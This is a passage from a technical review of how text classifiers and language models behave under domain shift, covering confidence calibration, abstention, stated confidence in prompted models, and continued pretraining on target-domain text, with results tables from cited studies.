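Harder test data lowers accuracy but doesn't have to raise expected calibration error (ECE), since a calibrated classifier would be less confident on harder items. In this respect, ECE is a fairer measure than the drop in accuracy from the source domain. But ECE can still mislead when the labelling rules change or when test items were chosen because a model got them wrong. For example, if a perfectly calibrated classifier labels 1,000 texts with 90% confidence and a benchmark keeps only the 100 it gets wrong, its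 ECE on that benchmark is 90 points.

### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence of a classifier that is already trained. The network gives each label k a score z_k, called a logit, and the method divides all the logits by one number T before converting them to probabilities:

confidence = max over k of exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With two labels and logits of 3 and 0, confidence is 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. Accuracy doesn't change, because the same label still scores highest. A developer picks the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out labelled data. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of one film review classifier from 6.63% to 1.84%.

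Guo and colleagues fit the temperature T on held-out data, which they assume has the same distribution as the test data. Suppose T lowers average confidence on the source data to 90%, matching the accuracy there. If accuracy on the target data is 70% but the logits are about as far apart as before, confidence stays near 90%. A larger T would correct this, but finding it requires labelled target data.

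Label smoothing changes the training targets instead. With three labels and a smoothing value of 0.1, the target for the correct label is 0.9 and the target for each of the others is 0.05. The network is then penalised for confidence above 90%, even when its prediction is correct.

### BERT and RoBERTa on three pairs of datasets

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, ran an early test of pretrained models under shift. They trained BERT, RoBERTa and two older networks on one dataset and measured ECE, with ten bins, on that dataset and a second one. The first pair was SNLI and MultiNLI. The second was QQP and TwitterPPDB, a set of tweet pairs in which, by their description, tweets count as paraphrases if they share a URL. The third was SWAG, where a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence, and HellaSWAG, a version built adversarially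 to be hard for pretrained models. The scores are averages over five runs:

| Training → test | Model | ID accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) | ID ECE | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → MultiNLI | ESIM | 88.3 | 60.9 | 1.33 | 12.78 |
| | BERT | 90.0 | 73.5 | 2.54 | 7.03 |
| | RoBERTa | 91.2 | 78.8 | 1.93 | 3.62 |
| QQP → TwitterPPDB | ESIM | 87.8 | 84.0 | 3.65 | 8.38 |
| | BERT | 90.3 | 87.6 | 2.71 | 8.51 |
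| | RoBERTa | 91.1 | 86.7 | 2.33 | 9.55 |
| SWAG → HellaSWAG | ESIM | 52.1 | 32.1 | 7.01 | 19.57 |
| | BERT | 79.4 | 34.5 | 2.49 | 12.62 |
| | RoBERTa | 82.5 | 41.7 | 1.76 | 11.93 |

Desai and Durrett conclude that pretrained models are much better calibrated than older ones on out-of-distribution data. Their results support this for two of the dataset pairs, but on the tweets, ESIM, an older model, had a slightly lower expected calibration error (ECE) than either pretrained model.

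RoBERTa lost 12 points of accuracy on MultiNLI and only 4 on the tweets, yet its expected calibration error was more than twice as high on the tweets. On MultiNLI, its confidence must have fallen nearly as much as its accuracy. The different rule for labelling paraphrases may explain some of the error on the tweets, because a classifier could not detect the change in the rule from the text.

On the source datasets, temperature scaling reduced the average ECE of both models to 1 point or less, while label smoothing raised it to between 7 and 8. On the OOD data, label smoothing alone beat temperature scaling alone in only three of six cases, though by a wide margin on HellaSWAG:

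| Test set | Model | No correction | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | BERT | 7.03 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 4.05 |
| | RoBERTa | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 | 5.93 |
| TwitterPPDB | BERT | 8.51 | 7.15 | 6.30 | 5.78 |
| | RoBERTa | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 | 5.31 |
| HellaSWAG | BERT | 12.62 | 12.83 | 5.73 | 5.34 |
| | RoBERTa | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 | 2.23 |

Temperature scaling did nothing for BERT on HellaSWAG because the best temperature on SWAG was 0.99, which leaves confidence almost unchanged, while the best on HellaSWAG was 3.61. For BERT's paraphrase classifier, the best temperatures were 1.34 in domain and 2.91 out of domain. Only the NLI pair had similar values (1.20 and 1.41), and scaling worked well there.

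Label smoothing probably helps on HellaSWAG because it lowers confidence everywhere, which makes a classifier underconfident on familiar text but offsets its overconfidence on text where accuracy collapses. It made RoBERTa slightly worse on MultiNLI, where there was little overconfidence to offset. A developer who doesn't know how far accuracy will fall therefore can't tell which correction to use. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so a few hundred labelled texts from the target domain would probably be enough to set it.

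### Confidence that keeps rising during training

Later work casts doubt on the good in-distribution results. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, tracked T5 and RoBERTa during fine-tuning. Confidence kept rising after accuracy levelled off, in wrong predictions as well as right ones. Larger models were also more confident in their errors than smaller ones, as were pretrained models compared with those without pretraining. A classifier that is about 95% confident in everything will have a low ECE wherever it is about 95% accurate, so a low ECE on an easy source dataset is weak evidence that a model is less confident when it is wrong.

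*Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) attributes part of the unreliability of confidence scores under domain shift to fine-tuning, which can erase pretrained features that help calibration. It uses the same three dataset pairs as Desai and Durrett.

Chen and colleagues then tested T5 on several of the shifts that BOSS also uses. They calculated ECE with 100 bins, so their figures are not strictly comparable with Desai and Durrett's:

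| Training data | Test data | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence (%) | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 86.5 | 94.9 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| | HANS | 55.1 | 92.4 | 37.3 | 28.9 |
| | ANLI | 31.3 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 44.2 |
| Amazon | Amazon | 91.0 | 95.7 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| | SST-5 | 69.7 | 82.8 | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| | SemEval | 55.0 | 76.8 | 21.8 | 10.4 |
| Civil Comments | Civil Comments | 86.1 | 94.2 | 7.7 | 3.2 |
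| | Hate Speech | 75.5 | 92.5 | 17.2 | 11.1 |
| | Implicit Hate | 60.6 | 89.7 | 28.8 | 21.4 |

Accuracy fell by 36 points from Amazon reviews to SemEval tweets, but the classifier's confidence fell by only 19. From MultiNLI to ANLI, accuracy fell by 55 points and confidence by just 9. T5's confidence on ANLI was slightly higher for wrong answers (86.4%) than for right ones (83.8%), so raising the confidence threshold would not help filter out errors. However, ANLI contains only items that similar models misclassified, which makes high confidence in wrong answers likely by construction.

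Chen and colleagues also report that calibration can improve under shift when the training dataset is the harder one and accuracy rises on the new data. The direction of the shift therefore affects both ECE and the source drop, but for different reasons. Calibration improves because these classifiers are overconfident nearly everywhere, so higher accuracy narrows the gap with the confidence they already had.

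Another remedy is to train a second model to predict whether the first is right. Chen and colleagues gave a separate T5 each text with the first model's prediction, and used its probability of "True" as the confidence score. On SemEval, average confidence in wrong predictions fell from 69.9% to 10.5%, and in correct predictions it fell from 82.5% to 41.6%. ECE rose from 21.8 to 28.3 because the new scores were far too low. But the gap between correct and wrong predictions grew from 13 points to 31, which makes the scores more useful for deciding which predictions to check. The method didn't work on ANLI, where wrong predictions still had higher confidence than correct ones. It also needs a large set of held-out labels.

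### Using low confidence to detect unfamiliar text

Confidence can also indicate whether a text comes from the training source. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2's film reviews, then gave them film reviews mixed with text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions. They treated low confidence as a sign that a text came from one of the other datasets.

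The measure is the false alarm rate at 95% recall (FAR95), which is the share of ordinary film reviews the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the out-of-distribution texts. A detector that guesses at random has a FAR95 of 95%.

| Model | Average FAR95 (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, word2vec | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| Bag of words | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| Convolutional network, GloVe | 63.1 | 72.5 |
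| RoBERTa | 43.0 | 88.7 |
| BERT Base | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 30.5 | 88.4 |

Several of the older models scored near chance, and below chance on some datasets. The bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17% on newsgroup posts, which means it was usually more confident when classifying the sentiment of a post on motorcycles or computer hardware than that of a film review. Newsgroup posts are often long, and a model that adds up evidence word by word can reach an extreme total on a long text even if no word expresses an opinion about a film.

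The pretrained models did much better, but catching 95% of out-of-distribution texts with BERT Base still means flagging a third of the ordinary reviews. The task is also easier than detecting most of the shifts in this report, because newsgroup posts are not reviews. The same confidence score can't reliably flag both texts from new sources and likely errors. For example, IMDb reviews come from a different source than SST-2, but BERT Base classifies 87.5% of them correctly. Well-calibrated confidence would be high on most of these reviews, so a detector based on low confidence would miss them.

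### Abstention and the gap between groups

In selective classification, a classifier labels only the texts on which its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains on the rest. Abstaining more often usually raises average accuracy on the remaining texts, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can also widen the accuracy gap between groups.

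Researchers fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI and divided the test data into six groups by label and by whether negation words such as "no" were present. When the classifier abstained on half the data, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. On Civil Comments, with groups based on toxicity and mentions of Christianity, abstaining more sometimes raised the worst group's accuracy slightly and sometimes lowered it. On a dataset of celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell steadily as the classifier abstained more.

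The mechanism depends on the margin, which is the confidence score with a plus sign if the prediction is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. For two labels, Jones and colleagues define the score as half the log-odds of the chosen label, so 0 means 50% and 1 means about 88%. With a threshold τ, the classifier is right on texts with margins of at least τ, wrong on those at or below −τ, and abstains in between. If F(τ) is the share of a group's margins below τ, then

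accuracy at τ = (1 − F(τ)) / (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

Suppose the margins in three groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 1:

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention (%) | Accuracy with abstention (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84 | 96 | 52 |
| 0.3 | 62 | 71 | 34 |
| −0.3 | 38 | 29 | 34 |

Abstention removes the low-confidence predictions in the middle of each margin distribution and keeps the two tails. In the third group, the larger tail consists of confident errors, so abstention lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal, accuracy rises with the confidence threshold if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below. Accuracy is likely to start below 50% in groups where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, as on HANS, because the shortcut makes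 the classifier confident as well as wrong.

One test of whether abstention favours some groups compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread them over the groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group. Training with Group DRO removed most of the problem. It made accuracy more similar across groups before any abstention, and worst-group accuracy then rose consistently as the classifier abstained more. Group DRO requires group labels for the training data, which a developer may not have for groups that become common only after a shift.

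### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Confidence in a prompted language model's answer can be measured by the probability the model assigns to the label word, a confidence number it generates when prompted, or how often its repeated answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that these measures are not interchangeable, and that users normally see only the generated text.

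Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared them for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on two sentiment datasets, one of product searches and one of question topics. The averages were:

| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 22.3 |
| Agreement among four answers | 0.573 | 29.6 |
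| Probability of the label word | 0.623 | 28.3 |
| Stated confidence | 0.661 | 23.5 |
| Stated confidence, weighted by digit probabilities | 0.670 | 23.4 |

Random numbers had a lower ECE than any of the real confidence scores in this table, which is a good reason not to rely on ECE alone. Even the best AUROC in the table is modest.

Stated confidence is also coarse. On SST-2, Qwen used only eight confidence values and gave 95% for more than half of its answers. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of predictions gave an accuracy of 97.9%, just short of 98%, but the next available threshold rejected 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues therefore averaged over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This gave hundreds of distinct values, and rejecting 28.1% of predictions was enough to reach 98%.

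Other studies disagree about which score is better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the better score can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason for poor stated confidence. The models it examines have an internal signal that tracks their accuracy well, but this signal is almost unrelated to the one that determines the number they state.

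### Instruction tuning and preference training

Pretrained language models tend to be well calibrated before developers turn them into assistants, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several earlier findings that this later training harms calibration. The training objective provides one explanation. Suppose 70% of the reviews that contain a certain phrase are positive, and a model gives "positive" a probability q. Ordinary training on labelled text minimises

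−0.7 · ln q − 0.3 · ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7, the calibrated value. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each correct answer maximises 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops a theory along these lines. It predicts calibration after ordinary training, but gives no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning or preference training.

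Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B further in three ways on the same data from seven tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers reduced its average ECE from 16.3 points to 3.4. Reinforcement learning reduced it to 13.5, and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, reduced it to 11.7. Xie and colleagues attribute the small improvements from the last two methods to higher accuracy. Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the results are better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration than that reinforcement learning damages it.

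Calibration suffers more in some models than in others. Without extra training, GLM-4-9B had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 1.6 and 8.6 points on the four classification tasks, while Gemma 3 4B had between 15.4 and 35.7. Fine-tuning does not reliably fix this. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence scores on six models and three datasets, and found that calibration could change considerably after one more pass through the training data.

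### Whether the repairs carry over to new data

Xie and colleagues tested their models on the same seven tasks used for training, and they warn that confidence may be unreliable on out-of-distribution questions. Other recent studies test models on data that differs from the training data, but mostly for question answering rather than classification.

Temperature scaling still transfers poorly to new datasets, as it did with BERT. In *BaseCal* (2026), temperatures fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on one question-answering dataset gave an ECE about 8.9 points higher on other datasets than on their own. A method that uses signals from the model's pretrained version, and needs questions but no correct answers, had almost the same ECE on other datasets as on its own. Label smoothing worked better than temperature scaling for BERT on HellaSWAG, but in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), models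 trained with it on one set of questions had calibration errors as high as 1.0, the maximum, on another.

Fine-tuning a model to give better confidence scores reduces calibration error on unfamiliar data, but the error remains higher than on familiar data. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), such training lowered the expected calibration error of a score based on agreement between answers from 17.6 to 9.7 points on familiar data and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar data. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict a model's accuracy from its internal activations. The probes carried over reasonably well to new datasets in the same field, but not consistently from factual questions to mathematics.

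Contamination is also a problem for prompted classifiers. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) acknowledges that its models may have been trained on the public datasets used to test them. A model that has memorised a test set will be confident and correct on it, so good calibration there is poor evidence that its confidence scores will be reliable on a company's own documents.

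## Continued pretraining on text from the target domain

The corrections in the last section change a classifier's confidence but mostly leave its errors in place. Continued pretraining is meant to reduce those errors by training the model on more text like the text it will classify. It needs no extra labels, which makes it attractive where labelling is expensive. It helped most on scientific papers, in an experiment where the labelled training data and the test data came from the same distribution. On the two WILDS text datasets, where the two distributions differ, it didn't help.

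### The procedure

For a model like BERT, the procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a model that has learned to predict missing words in general text.
2. Collect unlabelled text from the target domain, hide some of the words, and train the model to predict them. BERT's original recipe selects 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged.
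3. Add a new output layer and fine-tune the model on labelled examples of the task.
4. Test the classifier on the target domain.

In step 2, models that generate text, such as Llama, predict the next token instead of hidden tokens. Researchers hope that either kind of prediction teaches the model something useful for the task. For example, to fill the gap in "the drug ___ the enzyme", a model has to learn how biochemists use words like "inhibits", which should also help it classify relations between chemicals and proteins.

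Domain-adaptive pretraining uses a large body of text from the whole field, such as millions of biomedical papers. Task-adaptive pretraining uses only the texts in the task's own training set, without their labels. That is far less text, but it is closer to the texts the classifier will label.

The source of the labels in step 3 also matters. If they come from the target domain, the only shift is between the original pretraining text and the task. If they come from elsewhere, the developer is adapting to a domain that has no labels, which is the problem that structural correspondence learning addressed for Amazon reviews. A developer with no text from the future test domain can only use text from related sources and hope that it is similar enough.

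### Four domains and eight tasks

In the best-known experiment, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (*Don't Stop Pretraining*, 2020) continued pretraining RoBERTa on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news articles or Amazon reviews, then fine-tuned it on two classification tasks from that domain.

"Don't Stop Pretraining" estimated how unfamiliar each domain was to RoBERTa by comparing the 10,000 most frequent words in each, leaving out very common words like "the". News and reviews shared many words with RoBERTa's pretraining text, and the two scientific domains shared far fewer. RoBERTa's pretraining data was not public, so the comparison used a sample from similar sources. That sample included the same news collection that served as the news domain, which explains part of the overlap with news.

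The scores below are F1 averages over five runs. The last column is a control in which the model continued pretraining on an unrelated domain, such as computer science papers for the news tasks.

| Task | Labelled examples | No adaptation | Domain text | Task text | Both | Unrelated domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical–protein relations (ChemProt) | 4,200 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
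| Sentence roles in medical abstracts (RCT) | 180,000 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 | 86.9 |
| Reasons for citing a paper (ACL-ARC) | 1,700 | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 | 66.4 |
| Relations in computer science (SciERC) | 3,200 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| Partisan news (HyperPartisan) | 500 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 | 76.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 115,000 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 93.5 |
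| Helpfulness of reviews | 115,000 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 | 65.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 20,000 | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

Domain-adaptive pretraining raised test scores by an average of 2.8 points across eight tasks, but more than half of the total gain comes from ACL-ARC, which has only 139 test items. The ACL-ARC score rose by 12.4 points on the test set but by 1.9 on the development set. On HyperPartisan, which has 65 test articles, the score rose by 1.6 points on the test set but fell by 4.9 on the development set. The average gain on the eight development sets was only about 0.6 points. The gains on ChemProt and SciERC are more believable because their test sets are larger and their development scores also rose.

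The scientific tasks gained more than the news and review tasks, as expected from the vocabulary overlap. But three of the four scientific tasks have few labelled examples, which could also explain the larger gains. The results on RCT partly separate the two explanations. Domain-adaptive pretraining added 0.4 points when the model was trained on all of RCT's labels, and 3.2 points when it was trained on only 500. A model can evidently learn from a large labelled training set much of what it would have learned from unlabelled text.

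The control shows that extra training on just any text isn't enough. Continued pretraining on an unrelated domain lowered the score on five tasks, raised it on two and left one unchanged. The domains overlap to varying degrees, though. Reviews and news share 40% of their frequent words, and a model adapted to news did about as well as plain RoBERTa on the two review tasks.

Task-adaptive pretraining can make a model worse on other datasets from the same domain. Gururangan and colleagues adapted RoBERTa to the RCT texts and then fine-tuned it on ChemProt, another biomedical dataset. The model scored 80.4, compared with 81.9 without the adaptation. Adapting to one small collection is therefore risky when future texts may differ from it.

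### What each version costs

For the version of RCT with 500 labels, the researchers compared the cost of several sources of unlabelled text:

| Text for continued pretraining | Training steps | Size | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 79.3 |
| The 500 training texts | 200 | 80 KB | 79.8 |
| The same, plus 50 similar texts for each | 1,100 | 3 MB | 80.8 |
| The same, plus 500 similar texts for each | 9,000 | 24 MB | 81.7 |
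| About 180,000 texts from the full RCT training set | 8,800 | 27 MB | 83.4 |
| Biomedical papers | 12,500 | 47 GB | 82.5 |
| Biomedical papers, then the 500 texts | 12,600 | 47 GB | 83.0 |

The similar texts were the nearest neighbours of each training text among a million biomedical sentences. A small bag-of-words model turned the sentences into vectors for this comparison.

Pretraining on 27 MB of text from the task's own source gave a score of 83.4, which was better than pretraining on 47 GB of biomedical papers. Using both raised the score only slightly, to 83.8. The 83.4 closed about half of the gap between RoBERTa without any adaptation and the best score with all the labels (87.8). Gururangan and colleagues describe it as 95% of that best score, which makes the gain sound larger than it is, because RoBERTa reached 90% without adaptation.

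### Why this doesn't measure transfer

In all eight tasks, the labelled training data comes from the same source as the test data. In the earlier notation, the experiment therefore measures how much continued pretraining raises TT (labels from the target), while a shift benchmark must measure ST (labels from elsewhere).

Continued pretraining can change TT and ST by different amounts. If it raises TT from 80 to 84 but ST only from 70 to 71, the classifier does slightly better on the target, but the target drop (TT − ST) grows from 10 points to 13.

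Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added unlabelled data to eight of the WILDS datasets and kept the labelled data and scoring rules the same. For Amazon reviews, they continued pretraining DistilBERT on about 269,000 unlabelled reviews by the test-set reviewers, then fine-tuned it on labelled reviews by other reviewers. For Civil Comments, they used 1.55 million unlabelled comments, most of them on the same articles as the labelled ones.

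| Dataset | Training | Average accuracy | 10th percentile or worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ordinary | 72.0 | 54.2 |
| | Continued pretraining first | 71.9 | 53.9 |
| | Ordinary, with labels for the extra reviews | 73.6 | 56.4 |
| Civil Comments | Ordinary | 89.8 | 66.6 |
| | Continued pretraining first | 89.4 | 65.7 |
| | Ordinary, with labels for the extra comments | 89.9 | 69.4 |

(Worst-group accuracy is higher here than the 56.0% in the original WILDS results because the training batches contain equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments.)

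All four scores fell slightly with continued pretraining, in most cases by less than the variation between runs. Unlabelled text had little room to help on Amazon, which partly explains the lack of improvement. Even adding the star ratings of the test reviewers' other reviews raised average accuracy there by only 1.6 points. Much of the remaining error probably comes from reviews whose text doesn't determine the rating.

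Sagawa and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones. The first is that online comments and product reviews are closer to BERT's pretraining text than scientific papers are. This fits the small gains on IMDb and AG News, but reviews don't obviously resemble the Wikipedia articles and books BERT was pretrained on. RoBERTa, despite its broader pretraining, predicted hidden words worse in reviews than in any of the other three domains, though this is partly because reviews are short, which makes the words harder to predict.

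Their second reason is that WILDS measures accuracy on groups of comments and on reviewers whose reviews the model classifies poorly, rather than on a new kind of text. This can't be the whole explanation either, because average accuracy didn't improve. A third possible reason is that both WILDS datasets have more than 245,000 labelled training examples. In the earlier experiment, the gains were small wherever labels were plentiful. The studies also used different models and amounts of text, so it is hard to say how much each difference matters.

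A more informative experiment, which neither study includes, would combine a large change of domain with labels from the source domain only, such as labelled news and unlabelled biomedical papers.

### Forgetting

A model that continues training on one kind of text tends to get worse at others. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025) defines catastrophic forgetting as a neural network's abrupt loss of earlier knowledge when it learns something new. Forgetting happens because the training loss in continued pretraining covers only the new text, so nothing stops the parameters from changing in ways that make predictions on the old text worse.

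Gururangan and colleagues measured this with the loss on hidden words, where lower is better:

| RoBERTa adapted to | General text | Biomedical | Computer science | News | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.63 | 1.08 | 2.10 |
| Biomedical papers | 1.63 | 0.99 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 2.59 |
| Computer science papers | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.92 | 2.78 |
| News | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
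| Reviews | 2.07 | 2.23 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 1.93 |

Adapting the model to reviews reduced its loss on reviews by 0.17 but raised its loss on general text by 0.88. If the losses use natural logarithms, the model's typical probability for a hidden word in general text fell from about 30% to 13%. Worse word prediction is a bad sign for a classifier that must handle several sources or whose target domain may change again, though it doesn't always mean worse classification, since fine-tuning can restore what a task needs.

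The most common remedy is replay, which mixes some of the original kind of text into the new training data. If a share α of the text is old, training minimises roughly

(1 − α) · loss on new text + α · loss on old text

so the model can no longer ignore its errors on old text. The right share depends on the size of the shift. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), an English model needed more replay when the new text was German than when it was more English. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* cites shares of 1% to 5% as effective, and *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that 10% preserved much of what a model had learned from invented biographies. Too much replay leaves less capacity for the new domain, as *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) warns.

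Replay doesn't have to reduce performance on the target domain. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), small models that kept training on some general text alongside specialised code or mathematics did better on both after fine-tuning than models that switched to specialised text alone. Developers of legal language models often mix general and specialised text for this reason, according to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

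Other remedies limit or undo changes to the parameters. *ADEPT* (2025) duplicates the layers that matter least for general text and trains mainly the copies. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) found that they could undo up to 60% of the updates to a model's attention heads (the parts that relate words to one another) without measurable loss of quality.

Instruction-tuned models can lose knowledge during continued pretraining. Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) note in *IKnow* that plain continued pretraining also damages their ability to follow instructions, which a prompted classifier depends on. One solution is to merge the adapted model with the original by taking a weighted combination of their parameters.

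### Medical and legal models against their own base models

Companies and researchers have released many language models adapted to medicine or law, usually claiming better results. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared each of ten medical language models with the general model it was adapted from. They chose the best prompt for each model from up to 110 combinations of format and solved examples, and counted a win or loss only if the difference was statistically significant.

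| Test | Medical model wins (%) | Tie (%) | Medical model loses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples in the prompt | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7 | 16.7 | 56.7 |

The losses were partly due to answer format. When Jeong and colleagues forced the models to choose one of the answer letters, the medical models' loss rate on knowledge questions without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%. But their win rate rose only to 16.9%, and most comparisons were still ties. So the medical models often had about as much knowledge as their base models but were worse at answering in the required form.

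When the medical and general models were both fine-tuned on each task, the medical models did 1.6% better on average on knowledge questions but not significantly better on clinical notes. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and errors, whereas many of the medical models had been trained on published articles, so they had arguably been adapted to the wrong domain for hospital notes.

Some of the developers trained their models on medical questions with answers, or on conversations, so these results don't isolate the effect of continued pretraining on raw text. Two models trained this way, Med42-v1-70B and Clinical-Camel-70B, outperformed their base model in most comparisons on clinical notes when the prompts included no examples. The base model had not been instruction-tuned, so the two models may simply have learned how to answer questions.

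Smaller classifiers in law still benefit from continued pretraining. Stammbach (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, continued pretraining ModernBERT, a newer BERT-type model, on 8.3 million US court opinions. ModernBERT had already been trained on two trillion tokens, about 500 times as many as BERT. Even so, the smaller version's F1 for sorting Supreme Court opinions into 14 subject areas rose from 65.3 to 67.5, and its score for picking the correct legal holding rose from 74.8 to 76.1. The larger version gained 0.7 and 1.7 points on the same tasks, but only the second gain was significant. After adaptation, the larger version was also worse at filling in terms from the European Court of Human Rights, a sign of forgetting within the same field.

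Adaptation also seems to help for languages that are less common in pretraining data. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining eight Qwen models (0.5 to 8 billion parameters) on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text and merged each with its original version. A judging model generally preferred the adapted models' answers, and most adapted models did better on medical exam questions. They showed no catastrophic forgetting on general benchmarks.

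The style of the answers improved before their factual accuracy did. The median model reached 90% of its gain in the judge's preferences after 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for exam accuracy, although the difference was not quite significant with only six models to compare. On health conversations scored against doctors' criteria, only two of the eight models ended above their starting point. A model can therefore write like a German doctor well before its medical accuracy improves, and scores from a judge that rewards the right tone would not show this gap.

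Doll and colleagues also describe an earlier study of Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text, in which specialised models beat general ones of every size from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. That study measured how well the models predicted the answers to multiple-choice questions, not how accurately they classified documents. The Portuguese and German results may look better than Jeong's because English medical text is already common in general pretraining data, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

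### Continued pretraining or a stronger general model

A developer considering continued pretraining should compare the adapted model with the best available general model, not only with its own base. In Stammbach's results, the larger unadapted ModernBERT outscored the smaller adapted one on both classification tasks (68.6 against 67.5, and 76.9 against 76.1). Increasing the small unadapted model's input from 512 to 8,192 tokens of each opinion raised its F1 by 8.5 points, almost four times the gain from legal pretraining.

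Specialised models also go out of date. Jeong and colleagues point out that the general Llama-3-8B outperformed a 70-billion-parameter medical model built on Llama 2 on a medical leaderboard. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that legal models built on older base models performed relatively poorly compared with modern general ones. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview on one legal score, 0.689 to 0.644, but the model's training used rewards, so this result isn't evidence for continued pretraining on raw text.

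Continued pretraining is most likely to help when the target text is unlike ordinary web text, labels are scarce, and the model has to be small. A small model may be needed because hardware is limited or the text is confidential. Stammbach notes that material sent to a commercial AI service could lose its legal privilege, which gives public defenders a reason to run their own model. In the German study, adaptation raised a 7-billion-parameter model's preference score against an unadapted 14-billion-parameter model from 0.26 to 0.46, close to parity. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), an earlier study by the same group, adaptation multiplied a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against a 24-billion-parameter general model by about 3.5, but the adapted model's answers were wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

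If the main problem is missing facts, Doll and colleagues recommend retrieving them from reliable sources instead of continuing pretraining. If the problem is a shift between labelled and unlabelled sources, the WILDS results give little reason to expect a gain, and checking for one requires a small labelled sample from the target domain. Task-adaptive pretraining takes little enough compute to try first, since it took only about 200 training steps on the 500-label version of RCT.

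## Whether larger, prompted and instruction-tuned models lose less under shift

Larger models and prompted models tend to be more accurate on unfamiliar datasets, and a strong general model often beats a smaller one adapted to the target domain. This doesn't mean that the stronger model loses less accuracy when the text changes. A small drop is harder to interpret for a prompted model, because it often scores low on the source dataset as well, having never learned that dataset's labelling rules.

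### Accuracy, drop and effective robustness

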